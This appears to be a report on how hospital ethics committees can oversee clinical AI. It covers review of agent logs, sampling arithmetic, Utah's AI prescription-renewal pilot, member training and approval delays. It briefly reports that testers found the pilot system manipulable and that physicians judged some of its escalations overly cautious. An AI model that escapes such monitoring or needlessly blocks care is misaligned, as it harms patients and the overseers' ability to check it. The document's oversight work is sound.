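A committee can learn a lot from a log without believing the agent's explanation. If the log is complete and secure, it shows what information the agent had, how old that information was, which options it listed, when it changed its recommendation and whether a human approved the result. The committee can check each of these against the chart or the hospital's rules.

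The stated reasons are useful too, because reviewers can compare them across patients. Suppose the agent often gives a poor performance status score as its reason for recommending palliative care. If it recommends chemotherapy to other patients with the same score and similar illnesses, the score cannot be the whole explanation. Reviewers could then look for another difference, such as age or insurance. They can also reject a reason as inadequate, whether or not it was the agent's real reason.

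In the constructed example, the log shows that the agent relied on an old score from a period of infection, that nobody had discussed the likely benefit with the patient, and that the result went out without human review under the existing rules. Those facts are enough for the committee to reopen the decision, arrange a new assessment and extend the rules to cover withheld treatment, even if it doesn't know what really caused the agent to change its recommendation.

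## How many AI decisions a committee can review, and how to choose them

A log lets a committee reopen an AI agent's decision, but someone still has to read it. The time this takes depends on how many decisions the agent makes, what share of them the committee reviews, and how long each record takes to read:

hours = decisions × share reviewed × minutes per record / 60

Suppose a hospital's agent makes 400 decisions a day and each record takes ten minutes to read. Reading them all would take 400 × 10 / 60, or about 67 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than eight people, weekends included. A committee that meets for two hours a month could read 12 of the month's roughly 12,000 records, or one in a thousand, if it did nothing else.

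Ten minutes is a guess, and a full transcript of a disputed cancer treatment would probably take longer. If three members read each record separately because reviewers often disagree, the work triples to 200 hours a day. Even one-minute summaries would take nearly seven hours a day to read.

Ethics services now handle far fewer cases than the hypothetical agent would make decisions. *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, a 2008 comparison of American and Japanese experts, cites an estimate of 36,000 requests for ethics consultation a year in the United States, involving roughly 29,000 consultants, or little more than one request per consultant. The estimate is old and the true number may now be much higher, but the agent would make 146,000 decisions a year in one hospital, about four times the estimate for the whole country.

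Figures from single institutions are also low. The scoping review *Clinical ethics consultations* includes a study of the intensive care unit at a 470-bed cancer center in New York, where 53 patients had an ethics consultation in 51 months, or about one a month. Most respondents to the survey *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams*, which also covered hospices, reported fewer than five consultations a year. A consultation usually involves long conversations with the family and staff, so a service that handles one a month could read more than one log a month, but it would need more staff to read hundreds.

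### Choosing cases by trigger

The simplest way to choose decisions is to review those in which something notable happened. A hospital can list these events as triggers, and software can search the log for most of them.

| Trigger | How the hospital would notice it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| An act that nobody can undo | The software checks each action against a list | Withheld or delayed treatment, unless the list includes it |
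| An override | The log shows that a clinician changed the decision | Errors that clinicians accepted, and all errors of an agent working alone |
| A complaint | A patient, relative or member of staff reports a concern | Patients who do not know that an AI system made the decision |
| A conflict with a stated wish | The software compares the decision with the patient's preference profile | Wishes that nobody recorded |

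Overrides are especially useful to review because a clinician who knew the patient has already found a reason to disagree. But the more independently an agent works, the fewer overrides there will be, so a falling number could mean that the agent has improved or that nobody is checking it.

The committee can read every case its triggers flag only if they flag few cases. If it has time for one decision in a thousand, a trigger that caught 1 percent of decisions would send it ten times as many cases as it can read. That would be 120 cases a month, or 20 hours of reading. Someone else would have to sort them first, as the nurses in Maastricht do with the records of patients who died. For an AI agent, a clinical ethicist might spend two minutes on each of the 120 cases, or four hours in total, and bring the most difficult to the meeting.

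A committee cannot use cases chosen this way to estimate how often the agent makes bad decisions. If half of the decisions the triggers flag are bad, the rate among the other 99 percent could still be close to zero, or it could be high because the triggers are set to flag the wrong things.

### What a random sample can catch

A random sample gives every decision the same chance of review, including those that nobody found suspicious. Suppose a fault affects a fraction p of decisions. A randomly chosen case is free of the fault with probability 1 − p, and n such cases are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one faulty case is therefore:

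1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the fault affects 1 percent of decisions, a committee that reads 12 random cases has an 11 percent chance of seeing it. It would have to read 299 cases for a 95 percent chance. That would take just over two years at 12 cases a month, and the agent would make about 3,000 faulty decisions in that time.

The formula assumes that reviewers recognize the fault whenever they see it. If they notice it only half the time, the effective frequency falls to 0.5 percent and the number of cases rises to 598. Half may be realistic, since Forster and colleagues estimated that an average physician recognized only 64 percent of adverse events.

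| Share of decisions with the fault | Cases needed for a 95 percent chance | Reading time at 10 minutes each | Cases needed if reviewers notice half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 5 hours | 59 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 10 hours | 119 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 50 hours | 598 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 499 hours | 5,990 |

Reviewers will also object to some sound decisions. Forster's physicians wrongly saw an adverse event in about 17 percent of the cases without one. If reviewers of an AI agent made mistakes at the same rates, one reviewer reading 299 cases would find about two of the three faulty decisions and wrongly object to about 50 sound ones. The committee would need further opinions on all 52 before it acted, which would add to the hours in the table.

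Reviewers' chance of finding a fault depends on how many cases they read and hardly at all on what share of the total those cases make up. A 5 percent sample of the hypothetical agent's decisions is 600 cases a month, enough to catch a fault that occurs in 1 percent of cases even if reviewers notice it only half the time. For a service that makes 200 decisions a month, a 5 percent sample is ten cases, which have less than a 10 percent chance of including that fault at all. A rule that sets only a percentage is therefore weakest when a system is new and has few patients, so it would be better to set a minimum number of cases as well.

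A committee can get more from a small sample by drawing it from the decisions that worry it most. Suppose an AI agent makes 400 decisions a day, 20 of which withhold a treatment that the patient asked for, and two of those 20 are unjustified. A random sample of 12 from all 400 decisions has about a 6 percent chance of including an unjustified refusal. Drawing all 12 from the refusals raises the chance to about 85 percent. The committee would then learn nothing about the other 380 decisions, so it should still draw some cases from the whole log.

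As a rule of thumb, if reviewers find no example of a problem in n random cases, its frequency is probably below 3/n. If a committee reviewed 12 random cases a month for a year and found no obvious faults, that would suggest that fewer than about 2 percent of decisions have one. For an agent that makes 146,000 decisions a year, such faults could still affect almost 3,000 patients.

### Comparing decisions across patients

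Some faults, like that of the organ failure model in Bern, cannot be seen in any single case. An unfair priority can be just as hard to see, because there may be a good reason for each individual decision.

Pattern review looks for such faults by counting. Suppose an agent recommends palliative care alone to 60 of 200 cancer patients over 75, and to 40 of 200 younger patients with the same diagnosis and performance status. If age made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. With 6 of 20 older patients and 4 of 20 younger ones, the percentages would be the same, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Pattern review therefore needs many more cases than a committee could read, but software can count them if the log stores the relevant facts in separate fields.

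A committee can also learn what an agent prioritizes by counting its decisions. It could find every case where a patient's stated wish conflicted with the safest treatment and count how often the agent followed the wish. The committee then does not have to rely on the agent's explanations. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) likewise set out to measure language models' values from their clinical decisions.

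A pattern is only a reason to look further. The older patients in the example may have had weaker kidneys, which would justify less chemotherapy. Reviewers could read a few pairs of similar patients, one older and one younger, or rerun some cases with only the age changed. They should also decide in advance which comparisons to make. If they test 20 unrelated comparisons and take seriously any result that chance would produce one time in 20, they have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

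A committee that can review 12 cases a month might choose six triggered cases that its staff could not settle, four random cases, and two cases from a pair of patients in a suspicious pattern. Four random cases a month make 48 a year, enough to catch a fault only if it affects about 6 percent of decisions or more. To find rarer faults, a hospital needs paid reviewers who read cases every week and bring the hard ones to the committee. Reviewing a 5 percent sample of the hypothetical agent's decisions would take them about 100 hours a month.

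### Utah's staged review of AI prescription renewals

A pilot in Utah provides real figures for a review that starts with every decision and later moves to sampling. The company Doctronic uses an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions there, and the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy supervises the pilot. The agreement gives no role to an ethics committee. The physicians who check the decisions judge whether a renewal is clinically appropriate, a narrower question than whether an agent weighed a patient's values properly.

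Doctronic operates in a regulatory sandbox, for which Utah has temporarily set aside some of its rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* contains the terms. Despite the word "draft" in its title, the agreement was signed in October 2025, and it runs for 12 months.

To renew a prescription, a patient first confirms their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against a pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If guidelines support a renewal, the software can approve 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. But the roughly 190 drugs it can renew include blood thinners and antidepressants, so a wrong renewal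 could do serious harm.

The agreement also has triggers for sending a case to a physician before the decision, rather than to a reviewer afterwards. The system must escalate a case if it is too complex, if information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication from the medicine. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician too.

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
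| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described physicians checking the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The signed agreement instead counts 250 patients overall, but the state later changed this. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. The page does not date the change.

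The other conflict concerns phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10 percent of cases in that phase, but under the agreement physicians review every decision then, and sampling starts only in phase three. The state's list of changes to the contract does not mention the share of cases reviewed in phase two.

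Counting by medication group is better than counting by patient. If each of the first 250 patients had renewed one drug, physicians would have seen an average of fewer than two renewals per drug and could easily have missed a fault in the handling of one blood thinner. With 250 renewals in a group, they have a 92 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 percent of that group, but only a 22 percent chance of seeing one that affects one renewal in a thousand. Phase three would be much weaker, because at 1,000 renewals a month, a sample of 50 to 100 would include a one-in-a-thousand fault in at most one month in ten.

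Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the numbers of approved and denied requests, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must also report complaints, any harm it learns of, and excerpts from a random sample of cases with identifying details removed. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status note from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy about three months after launch, says the office had received two monthly reports and no reports of serious safety incidents. The company had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

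### What the Utah results measure

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated 28 percent. The first physician to look at a recommended renewal agreed with it 91 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 97 percent after a second physician read the cases the first had not approved. Physicians considered 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious.

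These percentages mean that for every 1,000 requests, the system recommended 720 renewals. The first physician approved about 655 of them, the second approved another 43, and about 22 remained without approval. Physicians thought the system could have renewed about 87 of the 280 prescriptions it escalated. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that physicians who did not approve a renewal wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. That is a milder objection than judging the renewal wrong.

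The 97 percent figure is less impressive than it looks. If a is the share that the first physician approves and b is the share of the remaining cases that the second physician approves, then:

final agreement = a + (1 − a) × b

The second reading can only raise agreement or leave it unchanged, because b cannot be negative. A second physician who decided by tossing a coin would have raised agreement from 91 percent to 95.5 percent. In Utah, b was about two thirds, so the second physician also declined to approve the renewal in roughly a third of the disputed cases.

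Nobody in this procedure rechecks the renewals that the first physician approved, although some approvals may have been mistakes. If a second physician had objected to 5 percent of the approved renewals, both physicians would have approved only 86 percent of the recommended renewals. A fair test would give the second physician a random mixture of approved and disputed cases, without revealing which was which. Until someone runs that test, 91 percent is the better figure to quote.

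The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, claims that physicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. This claim has the same problem. Second readings of disputed cases alone cannot show how often physicians agree. Even if the claim is correct, that level of agreement may be a low standard, given how often physicians disagreed in Forster's experiment.

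Physicians also based their judgement on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a fainting spell, the reviewer might see a record that looked complete and reassuring. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records, and the slides list better record access among the pilot's enhancements. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

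Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates out of excessive caution. This would spare some patients a delay but add risk, because the additional approvals would come from cases that the system now finds difficult. The earlier 91 percent was for easier cases, so physicians should review the new approvals separately. According to its data sheet, the state is not rushing to make the system less cautious.

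### The medical board's objection

In a letter dated April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the pilot agreement only after the system was live, and strongly recommended suspending the program immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical review of doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who go without this review may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

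The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two agencies responsible for the pilot said that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the program was already operating at the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to look at the agreement rates and escalations with them.

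That answer was reasonable for phase one, but it does not address the board's greatest fear, renewal without a physician's prior review. In a June letter, the American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness. A routine check of the finished record might miss that illness if the chatbot never asked the right question.

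Alan Smith, chair of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, told the Associated Press that the message to doctors had been "And no, you don't have a say in it." Its article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the program is a doctor. Minutes of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) record Smith asking whether the board could propose a working group or peer review committee with the AI office. A joint working group now meets regularly and comments on new proposals.

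Utah has written stricter terms for pilots in which AI starts new treatment, such as one for mild acne. In the initial stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. A company can apply to move to the next stage only after physicians and the system agree in at least 95 percent of cases and the system has missed none of its mandatory stops across hundreds of cases. Later, physicians must review a sample of at least 10 percent of cases each month, and a severe adverse event returns the system to full review. Doctronic's signed agreement lists how often the system agrees with physicians as a benchmark but doesn't set a required rate.

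In July 2026 physicians were still reviewing all of Doctronic's renewals, and the company expected to switch to full automation soon. The state has since removed two drugs from its list, the headache medicine butalbital and the heart rhythm drug flecainide. The agreement ends in October 2026. The state has not announced an extension in its published answers, and the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy would have to make a new decision to continue the agreement.

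## Training committee members to review AI

Bisson and colleagues call for training as well as templates because ethics committee members may have to judge AI systems without having studied one. Utah's reviewers, by contrast, were physicians checking prescription renewals, a task they already knew well.

### What members lack

For *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026) interviewed 25 people from 10 of Tanzania's health research ethics committees between October 2023 and June 2024. Fifteen were committee members and ten ran the committees' offices. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes.

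The members lacked technical expertise more than general experience. Ten of the 15 had served for more than five years, and they included five doctors and three lawyers, but only one information technologist. One head of office said that training mostly covers conventional ethics and clinical trials, "leaving us uncertain how to support the committee effectively". Another said that staff can check whether forms are complete, but "evaluating algorithmic fairness or bias is beyond our capacity". The committees also lack software for checking datasets or monitoring an algorithm's outputs, and training would not provide it.

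The interviews record what people believed about their own abilities, and nobody observed the committees reviewing an AI project. Members' confidence may not reflect how well they ask questions or spot serious faults.

Experts elsewhere describe a similar gap. Haule and colleagues cite Ugandan research that also found committees relying on outside experts. In Europe, *Proposals for adaptation of ethics review processes* (Aliukonis, Gefenas and Lukaševičienė, 2024) lists a lack of technical knowledge among the problems committees face with new technologies. For *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (2026), Fantus, Li and colleagues held two focus groups with 13 developers and researchers from five US academic institutions. One participant wanted IRBs to include "someone who actually understands AI".

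The 28 papers covered by the 2023 review *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics*, all published between 2016 and 2021, often described boards that lacked the knowledge and tools to judge AI projects. Boards concentrated on consent and data privacy and paid less attention to whether the algorithm worked. Some researchers thought their AI projects raised the same issues as other research with large datasets, so they were not worried. That may be true of privacy, but a board that checks only how researchers handle data won't find out whether an algorithm for detecting cancer misses many cases.

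### A three-hour module

*Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* (Aucouturier and Grinbaum, 2025) describes a short course that addresses the lack of training on AI in healthcare. The paper cites a 2017 review of ethics teaching that covered 66 empirical studies and 106 courses, none of which offered specific training on the subject. Aucouturier and Grinbaum consulted experts, many of them committee members, and began running sessions in June 2024. They have trained research ethics committee members in France and South Africa with the course.

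Trainees receive a two-page checklist and a glossary in advance. The session has three parts of about an hour each:

1. A trainer presents the main technical and ethical aspects of AI in healthcare.
2. Groups carry out mock reviews of invented research projects.
3. The groups share their findings and discuss them.

The checklist has 39 items under eight headings. Four headings cover what the AI does in the project, whether anyone can explain and reproduce its outputs, where the data come from, and whether the system treats different groups fairly. The other four cover cybersecurity and biological misuse, human oversight, patients' welfare and autonomy, and effects on society and the environment. Some items cover matters that a medical committee might overlook, such as fair pay for the people who label training data and the risk that doctors lose skills they no longer practice. The glossary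 explains twelve terms, including "fine-tuning", "synthetic data" and "hallucination" (an output that is plausible but false).

The three practice cases are a coaching app for people with depression, an AI system for designing antiviral drugs, and a system for detecting breast cancer. Trainees first use the checklist to find the main ethical issues, then select the serious ones and write recommendations. The second step matters more, because almost any project will raise a dozen minor concerns. In the drug case, for example, the applicants plan to publish their data and model for researchers worldwide. Sharing data and models is normally good, but this data would include hypothetical virus variants that someone could misuse.

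### The breast cancer case, as a trainee would review it

In Aucouturier and Grinbaum's third case, a group of European hospitals wants to train a model to detect early signs of breast cancer on MRI scans. Each hospital analyzes its own scans and sends only updates to a central model, a method called federated learning. Doctors will later upload a patient's scan and receive a report that highlights areas of concern. The applicants promise expert-level performance and hope to develop a commercial product.

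A trainee might first notice a problem under the heading on data. The applicants emphasize that the central system neither sees nor stores individual patients' data. But doctors will upload whole scans when they use the finished system, and the committee should ask where those scans will go, because the applicants do not explain this.

Under bias and fairness, the checklist gives sex and geography as examples of categories that a dataset should balance. Sex is not much help with breast cancer, so the trainee would have to think of age, ethnic group and type of scanner instead. Another concern, under human oversight, is that a busy doctor could pass on the system's report without examining the scan, because it will look like a standard radiology report, ready to share with an oncologist. To reduce this risk, doctors could record their own reading before they see the system's.

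Aucouturier and Grinbaum identify overreliance, bias and the difficulty of explaining the model's decisions as major issues. They treat deliberately corrupted data and leaks of personal information through the model's updates as secondary. They do not mention that the applicants describe no study to test whether the model reaches expert level, which may be the most serious problem.

The checklist might not lead a trainee to notice this. Its only item on validation concerns reproducibility, which the glossary defines as getting the same result when the system runs several times. A reproducible model can still make the same mistake every time. Another item covers false positives and false negatives, but it appears under cybersecurity. No item covers whether a model will keep changing after approval, although the hospitals will update this model in real time. Trainers who use the checklist could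 easily add items on both points.

In a strong recommendation, a trainee might ask the applicants to freeze one version of the system and test it on scans from hospitals that supplied none of its training data before doctors use it to care for patients. The trainee might also ask them to compare its results with biopsies and later diagnoses, and to report missed cancers and false alarms separately for each age group, ethnic group and type of scanner.

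### What the trainers learned

Most of Aucouturier and Grinbaum's lessons concern the trainers. Committee members already have biomedical expertise, so trainers should offer their own expertise with humility and be prepared for some trainees to know more about the technology than they do. Trainers need simple but accurate language for subjects such as large language models, and ideally a background in the history and philosophy of AI. They should also warn trainees that a checklist can oversimplify a project.

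Trainers should also stress how quickly AI changes. Many committee members ranked hallucinations as their most serious concern, although Aucouturier and Grinbaum consider the problem less relevant to the latest models than to those of 2021 and 2022. Members may have been right to worry, since users who rarely see a false statement may stop checking for one. Aucouturier and Grinbaum expect their training materials to last at least five years, which seems optimistic given their own advice about how quickly AI changes.

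Kinoshita, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening Ethical and Social Perspectives for AI in Healthcare*, asked how committee members should weigh checklist items against one another to reach a decision when many of the items have no yes-or-no answer. They pointed to attempts to measure people's ethical concerns numerically. Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2026), in *Adressing the Value of Checklists in AI Ethics Training*, replied that an hour's work usually produces five to ten relevant questions about a project, and that members must decide through discussion which are serious. They wrote that a numeric score might help members agree but "must never be the final word".

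This is a reasonable answer because an average score can hide the reason for a disagreement. New members still need a way to judge seriousness, and the original article suggests looking for problems that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

### How other courses compare

The module grew out of irecs, an EU-funded research ethics project that, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, ran from October 2022 to September 2025. The project also produced free online modules on AI in healthcare, gene editing, biobanking and extended reality. People can take these in any order through The Embassy of Good Science's *irecs Learning Resources*. The Embassy's *IRECS trainer guide* covers basic technology, ethical issues and case studies based on research proposals. The European University Association's *irecs project launches new research ethics training in emerging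 technologies* announced a two-day session in Amsterdam to prepare trainers.

Two national courses fit AI into general ethics training in different ways. Children's Health Ireland's *Research ethics course for the public and patients now on HSeLanD* describes an online course that prepares people to contribute to ethics review. *Effectiveness of a structured teaching program for the improvement of knowledge* (Ghimire, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a course for members of 11 committees in Nepal.

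| Course | Length | Content | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aucouturier and Grinbaum | 3 hours, in a group | AI in healthcare, with mock reviews | Research ethics committee members; also suitable for university courses |
| irecs online modules | Self-directed; learners choose their modules | Four technologies, including AI in healthcare | Committee members, other ethics reviewers, students |
| Children's Health Ireland | 5 online modules | General research ethics; the fifth module covers AI and biobanking | Public, patients, researchers, staff |
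| Nepal | 11 sessions over 2 days | Health research ethics | Members of institutional review committees |

The three-hour module gives trainees the most concentrated practice on AI, but it is meant for people who already understand research ethics, so a new member would probably need a general course first. Many such courses exist. The Embassy of Good Science's *List of online available training options for members of research ethics committees* describes a collection covering conventional topics such as good clinical practice, informed consent and vulnerability.

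Aucouturier and Grinbaum's three practice cases are all research proposals, so they prepare members to review systems before use. A clinical ethics committee that examined an AI agent's decisions would need different exercises. Its members could read the summary of one decision, judge the decision, and then read the full log to see what they had missed.

### What members need to be able to do

A three-hour course is too short to teach a chaplain or a lawyer data science, but most committee members would probably need only three skills to review AI.

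Members should learn to notice when an AI system lacks a validation study, meaning a test on patients whose data the developers did not use for training, preferably from another hospital. They can do this without knowing how the model works.

**Asking about errors in different groups.** A member with no statistical training can ask how often a model makes errors in each group of patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have cancer and a model detects 920 of the cases, or 92 percent. If 900 of the patients are white and the model detects 855 of their cancers (95 percent), it detects only 65 of the 100 cancers in everyone else (65 percent). The overall figure looks good because most of the patients belong to the group for which the model works well.

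A committee member should call an expert if the applicants' answer depends on a measure that nobody on the committee can explain, if the model will change during the study, or if the applicants claim to have validated the model but cannot say on whom.

The Research Data Alliance (2024) recommends teaching reviewers to distinguish ethical risks from technical ones. This could help a committee decide which questions to send to a specialist, but it could also lead members to treat accuracy as somebody else's concern. The two kinds of risk can overlap, as with the 35 missed cancers in the example, which are both a technical failure and an injustice.

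### Train everyone or bring in an expert?

A committee could instead leave the technical questions to a specialist. Which option takes less time depends partly on how many AI projects the committee reviews. Training 15 members for three hours takes 45 hours of their time, plus the trainer's. A consultant who spends two hours on each project could review 22 projects in those 45 hours. A committee with four AI projects a year might prefer a consultant, while one with 50 would benefit more from training. Members also leave and the technology changes, so the committee would have to repeat the training.

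Relying on outside consultants has several drawbacks. In the United States, they cannot vote. In a small research community, the best-qualified person may be the applicant's collaborator. Tanzanian staff told Haule and colleagues that coordinating outside reviewers added to their workload and that projects piled up when those reviewers were unavailable.

A permanent technical member can vote, attend every meeting and explain technical points to colleagues. But an expert in medical imaging may know little about language models, and other members may defer to the one person who seems to understand the subject. Technical experts may also lack training in ethics. The developers who spoke to Fantus and colleagues had mostly learned about AI ethics informally, and one had started to take it seriously only after journal reviewers raised it.

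*Artificial intelligence in neurology, ethics, recent guideline, and law* reports that, under Indian guidance, committees that regularly handle AI should include technical and legal experts, and all members should receive continuing training in data analytics and machine learning. Aliukonis and colleagues also suggest separate digital ethics committees that specialize in AI projects. Several hospitals could share one to spread the cost of scarce experts, but researchers might then have to satisfy two committees.

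Most committees would probably do best with a short course for everyone and access to at least one expert. Members who haven't taken the course may not realize that they need the expert, and even those who have may recognize a problem but be unable to judge the applicants' answer on their own.

### Does training improve reviews?

Aucouturier and Grinbaum report that participants in their sessions found a detailed checklist well suited to a complex and changing subject. This qualitative feedback shows that the trainees valued the materials, but not that they reviewed projects better afterwards. A group typically produces five to ten questions in an hour, but that is not good evidence of better reviewing either, because nobody has reported how many an untrained group would produce or whether the questions were the right ones.

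Ghimire and colleagues used a more formal method, giving committee members in Nepal a 38-item questionnaire before and after the course. It measured knowledge of research ethics, and a member could learn the correct answers without getting better at finding faults in a proposal. The study also had no untrained group for comparison. Stronger evidence on irecs might come from its final evaluation report, which is listed as a project output in CORDIS's *improving Research Ethics Expertise and Competences to Ensure Reliability and Trust*.

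A better test would randomly assign committees to receive training now or six months later. It would assign whole committees rather than individual members, because trained members would share what they learned with colleagues. Both groups would have the same checklist, so any difference would come from the training.

Each committee would then review 16 invented proposals, as in the test suggested earlier for templates. Eight would be sound and eight would have one serious fault planted in them. Some of the faults should not be on the checklist, to test whether members can think beyond it. The researchers would count the faults found, the false alarms, and how often each committee called an expert when it needed one. They should test the trained committees again just before the other group's training begins, to see how much members have forgotten.

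If untrained committees found 40 percent of the faults and trained ones found 60 percent, the researchers would need about 95 independent judgements in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Twelve committees per group, each reviewing eight faulty proposals, would make 96 judgements. The researchers would need somewhat more than that, because a committee that misses one fault is more likely to miss others, so its judgements are not independent.

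## Why reviews are delayed and what shortens them

An ethics committee is one of several bodies that must approve an AI project in a hospital. Even a well-trained committee with a good template cannot speed up a project that is waiting for a lawyer to sign a contract. A hospital that wants faster reviews therefore has to find out where its projects are held up.

### One project, five approvals

Suppose a hospital wants to test a company's AI tool for reading chest X-rays and buy it if the study goes well. The project might need five approvals, some of which can run at the same time.

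| Approval | Main question | Where the project may wait | What the team may already have answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics | Are the risks to participants acceptable? | For the next meeting, then for the team's reply to questions | Usually nothing, if this comes first |
| Privacy | Is the use of patients' data lawful? | For the company's description of its data flows | What data the tool uses, and why |
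| Security | Could an outsider reach the data or disrupt the tool? | For technical documents and tests | Where the data go |
| Procurement | Which product should the hospital buy, and on what terms? | For scoring, suppliers' objections and signatures | Whether the tool is accurate and secure |
| AI governance | Should the hospital use the tool, and who will monitor it? | For a meeting of senior staff | The tool's purpose, accuracy and risks |

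Several of these groups need to know where patients' data go. Each has a good reason to ask, but the team has to write the answer again for every form. If the company changes its answer during the reviews, the groups that have already approved the project may be relying on outdated information.

Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues followed a program of this kind in England in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. In 2023 the National Health Service (NHS) offered £21 million to help 66 trusts, the organizations that run its hospitals, use AI on chest X-rays and CT scans. The trusts worked in 12 regional networks. Contracts were expected by November 2023, but the three networks the researchers studied most closely signed theirs in March, May and September 2024. By June 2025, 43 of the 66 trusts were using the tools.

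Some of the delay came from procurement. Each network received four to nine bids, and some panel members had so much technical material to read that they could easily have missed key details. Unsuccessful suppliers disputed decisions, sometimes with legal challenges. The networks could choose a tool but had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, so in some networks every trust completed its own.

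Local approvals for data protection and patient safety caused further delay. Each trust had its own forms, and many would not or could not accept another format, so staff had to redo the paperwork. In some trusts, they also had to wait for a committee that met infrequently. Dedicated project managers helped because they knew whom to ask and kept track of deadlines. At one trust, the clinical safety officer assessed the hazards during an extended project meeting, which sped up approval.

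*Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* describes similar problems in implementing a tool that detects spinal fractures. NHS trusts wanted different documents and interpreted national rules differently, which contributed to delays of several months to more than a year. One site withdrew. *Data and data privacy impact assessments in the context of AI research* notes that local approval covers clinical safety, technical feasibility and cybersecurity as well as data protection. A faster research ethics committee would not have shortened any of these steps.

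### How long ethics approval takes

In 2025, UK research ethics committees took a median of 29 days to give a final opinion on commercial studies and 28 days on others, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026). Full approval, which adds checks on governance and legal compliance, took 73 days for commercial studies and 70 for others. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Clinical Research Delivery key performance indicators* (2026) show that only 58 percent of studies opened to recruitment within 60 days of approval, against a target of 90 percent.

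Review times in the United States vary widely between institutions. The table uses Boston University Medical Campus' *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026), Mount Sinai's *Q3 July to September 2025 Quarterly Report* (2025), Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* (2025), and monthly figures from UT Southwestern. The Indiana report also gives medians from the body that accredits research protection programs.

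| Institution and period | Full board | Expedited | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston University Medical Campus, third quarter of 2026 | 22 days | 5 days | 7 days |
| Mount Sinai, third quarter of 2025 | 60 days | 36 days | Not given |
| UT Southwestern, December 2023 to December 2024 | 38–85 days | 24–51 days | 9–25 days |
| Indiana University, first three quarters of fiscal year 2025 | 14–39 days | 17–22.5 days | 9–13 days |
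| Accreditation body's medians | 42 days | 18 days | 10 days |

None of these figures separates AI projects from other research. In Tanzania, committee staff told Haule and colleagues that AI projects need extra meetings and follow-ups. The committees' written procedures do not cover AI, so staff have to interpret general rules, which slows the review. But the interviews did not measure how much time this adds.

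A long approval time does not necessarily mean a slow committee. *Research ethics review at University Eduardo Mondlane (UEM)/Maputo Central Hospital, Mozambique (2013–2016)* timed each step at a new committee. On average, a project waited 16 days for its first meeting and 7 more for the committee's comments. The researchers then took 36 days to reply, and the committee needed only 3 days to give final approval. (The overall average was 56 days, less than the sum of the steps, perhaps because some projects skipped a step.)

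Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, found a similar pattern in an American study at 14 sites. Local researchers took an average of 45 days to submit their applications, while the boards took 14 days to approve them. In Boston, however, the IRB office held full-board applications for a median of 21 days, and the investigators held them for one. A hospital should therefore record who has each application each day before it decides what to fix.

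Costs are less certain than times. In *Time and costs of the ethics approval process for retrospective studies* (2026), Linderkamp, Papazacharias and colleagues estimated that approval for a study of existing records at Hannover Medical School costs €403 to €844, covering 4 to 10 hours of the applicants' time and 4.5 to 8.5 hours of the committee's. The researchers got these hours by asking ChatGPT and Gemini, so the estimates are little better than guesses.

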